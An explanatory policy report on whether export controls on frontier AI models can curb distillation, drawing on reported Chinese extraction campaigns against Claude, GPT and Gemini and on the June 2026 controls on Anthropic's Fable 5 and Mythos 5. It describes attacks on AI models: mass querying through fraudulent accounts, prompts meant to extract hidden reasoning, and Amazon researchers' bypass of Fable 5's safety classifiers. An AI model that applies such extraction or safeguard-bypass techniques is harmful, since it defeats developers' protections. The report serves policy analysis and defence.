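# Whether export controls on frontier AI models can stop distillation without a full ban

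## What is distillation, and what can an export control on a model restrict?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A rival company can also use it with only a customer's access, by asking the teacher questions and saving the answers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of systematically distilling American models. The United States already limits China's supply of advanced chips through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain items to certain places or people. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models made by the American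 company Anthropic.

### How a student learns from a teacher

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes distillation in a few symbols. The distiller sends the teacher T a series of questions q₁, q₂, …, qₙ and receives the answers rᵢ = T(qᵢ). The question-and-answer pairs make up a dataset D, and training on D produces the student, S = Train(D). Training here means showing the student each question and adjusting its internal numbers until it tends to produce the teacher's answer or something close to it. The student is usually a working model that has already learned from a large part of the public internet, and distillation adds skills to it.

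Most of the labour goes into the dataset D. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built such a dataset in the open and ran more than a thousand controlled experiments to test the steps. They first tried 27 sources of questions for coding, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science. People had written some of the questions on forums and in contests, and a model had generated others. They then filtered the questions, and found it worked well to keep those that a language model rated as hard or answered at length. Next they collected the teacher's answers along with its written reasoning, often asking the same question many times, which multiplied the size of a source by sixteen or more. Finally, they tried to filter out bad answers, but no filter they tried gave a significant improvement. With 1.2 million examples they trained a small model that scored 53% on the 2025 edition of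 AIME, an American mathematics contest. This was 15.3 points above a model of the same size that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled from its own flagship.

In one set of experiments, QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the tests. This is a reason for caution about controls aimed at the most capable models, because a distiller may not always need the strongest model on the market. The students in these experiments were small, however, so the result may not apply to a company training a very large model.

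A distiller can also use an answer more than once. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. A control that cuts off access therefore doesn't stop a distiller from using the answers it has already saved.

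Policy texts now use "distillation" to mean more than copying a model's answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four ways a distiller can use the teacher model. The teacher can write new training material, spell out its reasoning step by step, correct errors in data the distiller already has, or grade the student model's attempts at a problem so that the student learns by trial and error. A grade may be only a few words long and still be valuable, because judging whether a whole codebase has been correctly translated into another programming language takes a very capable model.

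Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, according to the Reuters investigation, and the distiller still needs advanced computing power to train and run the student model.

### Theft of weights, and distillation with permission

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines them as parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Together with the model's architecture, they make up the whole working model, so anyone who copies them can run it independently with all its abilities. A distiller instead gets a different model, the student, which resembles the teacher mainly in the areas the distiller's questions covered. American developers have spent heavily on guarding their weights against hackers and disloyal employees, but CNAS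 points out that distillation bypasses all of those defences because the distiller never accesses the weights.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and after that nobody controls who uses it or what they train on its outputs. This matters for controls on other models too. CNAS argues that once one Chinese developer has distilled an improvement from an American model, other Chinese developers can freely distil it from the first developer's model.

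Much distillation happens with permission. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller open-weight ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions. According to *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's inner activations or on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word, while an outsider sees only the finished output.

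Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks a model provider's terms or access rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems. American official and think-tank texts also use the terms "adversarial distillation" and "distillation attacks", which can be narrower. CNAS uses its term only for extraction at scale on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction, so an American start-up that broke OpenAI's terms to build a rival product would not count.

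China's government rejects the accusation. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral technique and a common practice among AI companies everywhere, and says that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry is right about the technique itself, and American developers agree. The dispute is over how Chinese companies obtained the American models' answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and the ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not address that charge.

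### Why one question gives nothing away

Most leading American models reach customers through an API (application programming interface). A customer's software sends a question, or prompt, over the internet and receives the model's answer. A prompt and its answer together are called an exchange. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and the customer never sees them or the model's architecture or source code.

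Companies other than a model's developer can also provide it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, serve models from their own data centres. When a customer uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share the customer's prompts or the model's responses with Anthropic. Routing services such as OpenRouter offer many providers' models through a single interface and pass requests on under their own credentials. The developer of a model on open sale can therefore monitor only some of the routes through which customers use it.

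Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an approximate version of a prompt that distillers sent repeatedly. It tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. A bank or a hospital might send the same prompt, and would get the same kind of answer at the same price. Anthropic says the purpose becomes clear only when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that every method it describes has harmless uses. A company that asks a strong model to grade its own chatbot's replies may be checking quality or may be training the chatbot on the grades. The provider cannot tell which from the exchange, because any training happens afterward, on a machine it cannot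 inspect.

Individual questions therefore provide little basis for deciding whom to restrict. A control on access has to distinguish between customers by who they are or how they behave over many exchanges.

### What an export control attaches to

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the BIS guide for exporters, whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. An exporter first looks up the item on a control list, then checks a chart that shows which listed items need a licence for which countries. Most low-technology consumer goods are not on the list and often need no licence. Some people and companies may receive goods only under licence, even when the item and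 the country would not require one, according to an older BIS primer (2020). An exporter must also apply for a licence if they know that a harmless-looking item is meant for a chemical weapons programme.

A licence requirement becomes a ban when the government refuses the licences, or when getting one is so slow or uncertain that sellers give up. The requirement can apply even if nothing crosses a border, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export".

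A November 2026 rule restricts chips in nearly all of these ways. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced computing chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. It also covers chips for data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company headquartered there. This last part regulates use, because the customer only rents time on a chip that may never go to China.

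An export control on an AI model could apply to any of four things, and its effect on distillation depends a good deal on which one.

Export controls already target chips. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so limiting chips also limits distillation. CNAS agrees that chip controls constrain how much a Chinese developer can absorb from distillation, but adds that a distiller generates its training data on American machines and saves its own scarce chips for other work. If both are right, chip controls make distillation harder to exploit but also give developers more reason to try it.

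A control on model weights would stop a developer from sending them abroad. The Biden administration created a control category for weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that contained it. Such a rule might help prevent theft, but it would not stop distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights.

Distillation requires access to a running model, so a control on access addresses it most directly. Such a control is also the most legally difficult, because lawyers dispute whether answering a question over the internet counts as an export.

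The last thing a control could restrict is the individual output. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses a suggestion by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. That could cover an answer about missile guidance, but it would not cover most of what a distiller collects, which is competent work on ordinary coding and reasoning problems.

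### From open sale to a full ban

Controls on access to a model range from none to a full ban. Under open sale, anyone who can pay may use the model. A ban on certain countries excludes customers located there, but not the foreign subsidiaries of those countries' companies. A ban on certain owners excludes those subsidiaries too, but still allows companies that no barred owner controls. An approved-customer rule allows only customers who have passed a check, wherever they are. A foreign-person ban allows only citizens, permanent residents and companies of the country imposing the control, so it excludes even allied governments. A full ban excludes everyone except the developer.

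This order is approximate, since an approved list of twenty companies is tighter in practice than a foreign-person ban that leaves a model open to every American. Companies can also set and enforce such restrictions themselves. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and under its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* it also refuses any organisation in which companies from China or another unsupported region own more than half, directly or indirectly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered a foreign-person ban, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the two models from all users, which made it a full ban in effect.

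A full ban blocks rivals from using a model, but it also blocks every legitimate user. Any narrower restriction leaves some customers with access, and rivals may find a way to use that access.

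## How much model output does a rival need, and how much does it gain?

A restriction that leaves some customers with access will probably let some of the model's answers reach rivals. If a rival needs hundreds of millions of answers to train a useful student model, the restriction could still be mostly effective, but if a few hundred thousand are enough, a small leak may defeat it. The size of the rival's gain matters too, because shutting out every foreign customer is hard to justify if distillation saves a Chinese developer only a few weeks.

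### What each use of the teacher requires

Developers train a large model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection that includes much of the public internet. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates high-quality solutions to problems. It then moves to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts difficult problems and receives a reward for the attempts that succeed. CNAS lists four uses of a teacher model: writing synthetic training data, spelling out its reasoning, cleaning data and grading answers. These uses come in at different points in training and need very different amounts of output.

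Synthetic data can be used in both pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training needs so much text that it would be hard to collect enough from someone else's model. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek-R1 was built on, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Fine-tuning needs far less. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, puts fine-tuning datasets at around a million prompts with high-quality answers in *How distillation is used today*. He adds that the prompts are now often harder to get than the answers.

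Teaching a model to reason in writing takes few examples, but they have to be good. Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a student model trained to imitate this text learns to do the same. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, which Epoch AI took as evidence that a limited amount of such material can turn a base model into a competent reasoner. R1's examples came largely from DeepSeek's own models. American developers usually hide the raw reasoning or show only a summary, so a distiller who wants it from an American model has to trick the model into revealing it. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on.

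Data cleaning requires more use of the teacher model, since the teacher has to process every document the distiller wants checked. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert describes this as the ordinary, rather benign majority of distillation, which uses a lot of computing to get a few good training tokens. Many models can do it, though one tends to be best. A ban on a single frontier model would therefore do little to hinder data cleaning.

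Grading is an odd case because the answers are short but the number of them can be huge. During reinforcement learning the student attempts each problem many times, and something has to score every attempt. A simple program can do this for mathematics and much of coding, by comparing the final answer or running tests. Elsewhere the developer needs a model as the judge. Epoch AI reconstructed R1's main reinforcement learning run as about 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 attempts per question. That makes 524 million attempts. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, only some of them for grading, and all of them together would have covered a little over two of the 8,000 steps. (Epoch AI inferred the number of questions from DeepSeek's earlier work and thinks the real one may be half as large, which hardly changes the comparison.)

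A distiller can avoid most of this traffic by buying a modest number of grades and training its own grader on them. Lambert suspects that DeepSeek was doing this or running a small experiment.

### The campaigns on record

The most detailed counts come from Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, which wanted Claude's skill at agentic coding, in which a model uses software tools to carry out programming work over many steps. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot AI accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges, covering tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. It later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek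 used its 150,000 exchanges for reasoning, grading and having Claude write replies to politically sensitive questions that would get past Chinese censorship.

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic wrote to two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, and that Alibaba had no comment.

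Those figures work out to an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day over the 45 days. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send that many in a morning. Some accounts may have been much busier, but the average suggests that a daily limit on each account would have to be low enough to seriously restrict ordinary customers before it hindered a large campaign.

Anthropic published larger numbers in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and over 23 million for Moonshot from May through July, and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had over 3.4 million in 17 days, and the phone maker Xiaomi had over 400,000 in 20 days. Alibaba's new period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two counts would include some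 exchanges twice. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over its 14 days, more than five times its total from the February report. The published counts don't show whether DeepSeek expanded its collection enormously or Anthropic had earlier missed most of it.

Anthropic also accused several of the companies of misusing their customers' data. The Chinese business news report *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (Caixin, 2026) describes the allegation that they sent Chinese users' data to Claude for use in distillation. If the allegation is true, it fits Lambert's remark about prompts, since a company with millions of users already has realistic questions and needs only strong answers to them.

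OpenAI's complaint is mostly about DeepSeek. In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security quotes another passage in which OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

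Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the language of the question. The range of topics suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google named no company and said that extraction attempts came from researchers and private firms worldwide. CNAS converts the prompts into 1 to 2.5 billion tokens and counts them as Chinese distillation. That seems too generous, because Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning the attackers wanted.

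In their September advisory, the three American security agencies named more companies but gave fewer figures. According to The Next Web's summary, they said DeepSeek had run campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025, and Alibaba had distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. They also named MiniMax and StepFun, and said Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens" from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a billion tokens is only 100,000 exchanges.

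None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that an embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and that the commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

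Nobody outside the American companies and agencies has checked these counts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter chip controls, which is a reason to read its descriptions of them with care. The counts could also be too low, since each provider sees only its own traffic and reports only what it caught. The counts don't show how many of the answers went into training. The networks that supplied the accounts also carried traffic from unrelated customers, so misclassifying that traffic would change the totals.

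### How the collected output compares with what training needs

An exchange can be a one-line grade or a long coding session, so the number of exchanges only roughly measures how much training material a distiller obtained. Lambert estimated in February that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He left DeepSeek out because its share was negligible.

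CNAS compares this estimate with R1's fine-tuning data, which Epoch AI had put at 6.4 billion tokens by assuming that each of the 800,000 examples was about 8,000 tokens long. Split evenly among the three companies, 150 billion to 400 billion extracted tokens would come to about 50 billion to 133 billion each, or 8 to 21 times R1's dataset. That is roughly one order of magnitude more, although CNAS writes that the extracted tokens would exceed the dataset "by orders of magnitude" even when divided. The split Anthropic reported was also far from even.

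The table applies Lambert's range to each company's own count.

| Company | Reported in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Tokens, at 10,000–25,000 per exchange | Multiple of R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 45–113 |
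| Alibaba | September | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 236–590 |
| Moonshot | September | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 36–90 |
| DeepSeek | September | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 19–47 |
| Zhipu | September | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| Xiaomi | September | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | 0.6–1.6 |

DeepSeek's recorded share in February was smaller than the fine-tuning set of its year-old model. The newer figures are more favorable to CNAS, and Alibaba's count from May to July would reach two orders of magnitude if the range applied to it.

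The comparison with R1 may well not hold. Lambert's range was a guess about two companies that mainly wanted long agentic sessions, in which the customer's software often resends the same files and earlier steps with each request. Much of the token count may therefore be repetition, whereas R1's 6.4 billion tokens are what DeepSeek kept after selecting good examples. R1 is also a dated point of comparison. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times as much would be very reasonable. By that standard, the February total was large but plausible for two companies to use, and he judged that it could meaningfully improve their post-training.

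The counts show more clearly how tight a restriction has to be. The Alibaba-linked accounts averaged 640,000 exchanges a day in the period covered by the June letter. At that rate they could collect 800,000 answers, the size of R1's fine-tuning set, in about 30 hours. If a safeguard stopped 99 of every 100 exchanges, they would still collect that many in about four months. A thousand accounts sending 26 questions a day each would need a month. Ten such accounts could collect the 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 behind the Shanghai Jiao Tong dataset in less than three weeks.

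A partial restriction can probably prevent uses that need a lot of model output, such as cleaning a large dataset or grading every attempt in a long training run. It would have to block nearly all access to stop a determined rival from collecting enough output for a fine-tuning set. Even if it failed to do that, it could delay the rival, which matters if the teacher model will soon be out of date.

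### What the student gains

The best public measurements come from open models, where the teacher, the student and the data are all visible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that learned from DeepSeek-R1. On the AIME mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, while the students with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6%, 55.5% and 28.9%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and the same students scored 62.1%, 49.1% and 33.8%. A student of reasonable size can get close to its teacher on such tests, but a very small one can't.

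Epoch AI then estimated how much more pre-training a model would have needed to reach the same scores without distillation. It would have needed several times as much for GPQA and more than a hundred times as much for MATH, another mathematics test. Epoch AI warns that such a large difference between the tests suggests the students had become good at particular kinds of question. Broader comparisons show smaller gains. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most that sixfold saving. People comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini, a distilled and probably much smaller model, preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini does worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

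From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI "weakly" guesses that distillation can give a developer results that would otherwise take several times as much computing, but that it doesn't make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. On this estimate, distillation would help both companies substantially but still leave them behind.

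More output doesn't guarantee a better student. Experiments by Guha and colleagues showed that the result depends heavily on the choice of questions and teacher, and Lambert reports many cases in which a particular teacher's answers made the student worse. A company that has distilled for two years has presumably learned which answers to ask for, and it would keep that knowledge even if its access were restricted.

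The Chinese papers in the Reuters review, carried by AsiaOne, show developers targeting particular skills. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, to teach a smaller model to organise such work. GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then, and a control on frontier models would not have affected either project.

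A model can gain only so much by imitating another, though it sometimes surpasses its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a while better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation inside the company. The more serious limit is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. A distiller can't buy those attempts from someone else's model, and generating them takes up most of the computing. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the large jumps in capability now come from this stage, and that distilled data mostly provides a starting point. That starting point is optional, since DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, without any reasoning examples to imitate, and it worked, though less efficiently.

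CNAS sees the two stages as more closely connected. A model that has learned from a better teacher can solve more problems in reinforcement learning, so it gets rewards on harder ones and develops better strategies. The developer can then feed the results into the next model's pre-training. Beren accepts that a model needs some early success before it can improve, but he thinks this rarely holds developers back. He names the variety and robustness of the training tasks as harder problems.

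The early R1 experiment supports Beren's argument in mathematics and coding, where a capable base model already solves some problems and a program can check the answers. CNAS's argument is stronger in fields where the student model almost always fails. Lambert similarly expects distillation to help most when a model enters a new domain, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. Otherwise, he thinks distillation's contribution is shrinking as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. If he is right, access to a new frontier model helps a rival most soon after the model gains an ability that no other model has.

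### How much of China's progress it explains

An American official familiar with talks between American and Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The security agencies' advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build their models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials in Chengdu defended the technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

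The agencies say DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent on data from malicious distillation. Epoch AI had examined the figure in early 2025 and found it believable, with about $5.3 million for V3's pre-training and perhaps another $1 million for turning V3 into R1. The two assessments are compatible because Epoch AI counted only the hardware time for the training runs, leaving out experiments and salaries, and a low hardware cost doesn't show where the data came from.

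CNAS infers the value of distillation from the effort the companies put into it. It argues that skilled companies in a brutal market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they ran such campaigns for nothing. This is a good reason to think that distillation helps them, but it doesn't show that it helps enormously. Querying someone else's model is cheap compared with hiring experts or smuggling chips, so a company would do it even for a modest improvement.

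CNAS also notes that China has few companies like America's Scale AI, which pay specialists to write training material, and suggests that Chinese developers may depend on American models instead. Beren suspects that they distil because it is cheaper and easier than hiring people. He doesn't claim to know how large China's data industry is, but he argues that the country has plenty of experts and could build one quickly if it needed to. He works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils, so he knows the work but isn't a neutral observer. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also predicts that losing access permanently would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent labs and milder for large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance that have their own data. How fast China could replace answers from American models with human-written ones is probably the most important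 open question here, and nobody in the dispute has estimated it.

The timing of China's progress also gives some reason to doubt the officials' claim. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by a Washington think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, tracks the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to roughly 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the earliest campaign on record, which the agencies date to late 2024, and the gap widened during 2025, when they say several companies were distilling heavily. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and without distillation the gap might have grown much more in 2025. SCSP itself warns that "convergence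 does not establish causation".

A proper test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. As CNAS explains, outsiders have neither the base model nor the company's own training data, and the distilled answers are scattered across the records of several American providers. Even with all of this material, the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might not apply to the next generation of models. Contamination is another problem. The public internet now contains so much model-written reasoning that Beren doubts even Microsoft removed it all when it set out to train a recent model without any. A Chinese developer can also pick up American models' answers from the internet, or from another Chinese company's open-weight model, without opening an account with an American provider.

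Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, and analysts have traced some models' habitual words and phrases to another company's models. This is decent evidence that a developer trained on another model's text, but it doesn't measure how much the developer gained. Test results are also ambiguous. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding and lag on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern, because technical skills may be easier to extract, but so could a decision to devote scarce computing power to the skills that customers pay for.

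## What happened when the United States cut off all foreign users in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, and the department lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June. This is the closest the United States has come to a full ban on a frontier model. The episode is good evidence of the drawbacks of such a control and how customers respond to it, but officials were mainly worried about hacking, so it is poor evidence about distillation.

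### Three days on sale

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic handled the first Mythos model in April. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it to 12 American technology and finance firms, and then to about 40 more American software companies, so that they could repair their systems before hackers had a similar tool. Anthropic later sent the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more.

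On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anyone could use Fable 5. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to refuse many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

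Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to bypass the classifiers. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

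Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

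The letter banned only foreign persons from using the models, but Anthropic shut out Americans too. It says it did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the deemed-export rule treats giving access to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle as an export to India. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could probably have checked the nationality of staff at some large business customers and kept serving those customers.

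Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by the following Tuesday. The first relief came on 26 June, when Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that it covered more than 100 American companies and agencies. Foreign governments and companies still had no date for getting Mythos back, and Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

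Four days later the department removed the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research.

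### Why the government acted

Amazon's report is the best-documented reason. Its researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask.

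The administration objected to Anthropic's attitude as much as to the flaw. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of a post by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue. These accounts are closer than they sound, because Anthropic openly regarded the finding as minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

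Lutnick's letter gave a broader reason. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald. Bloomberg read the letter as giving no basis for the restrictions beyond citing the laws that cover such users. The letter seems to have described a type of risk without citing a specific incident.

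In early June, Anthropic gave SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, access to Mythos as part of the Glasswing expansion. The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke the access over the carrier's alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which draws on reporting by Wired, puts the company's 2024 revenue in China at about $1.9 million and its staff there at seven. Officials were worried about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom itself set up a joint venture with state-owned China Unicom in 2004 and still lists a stake in it worth roughly $17 million. The company denies any ties to China.

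Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, officials first threatened Anthropic with export controls at this point. Anthropic's side and Wired both say there was no such threat. The idea of controls predated Amazon's report. The Washington Post found that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Herrera and Nolan.

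The scope of the order also suggests that the jailbreak wasn't the only reason for it. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and had been given to selected partners. Cutting those partners off makes more sense if officials had stopped trusting Anthropic's choice of them.

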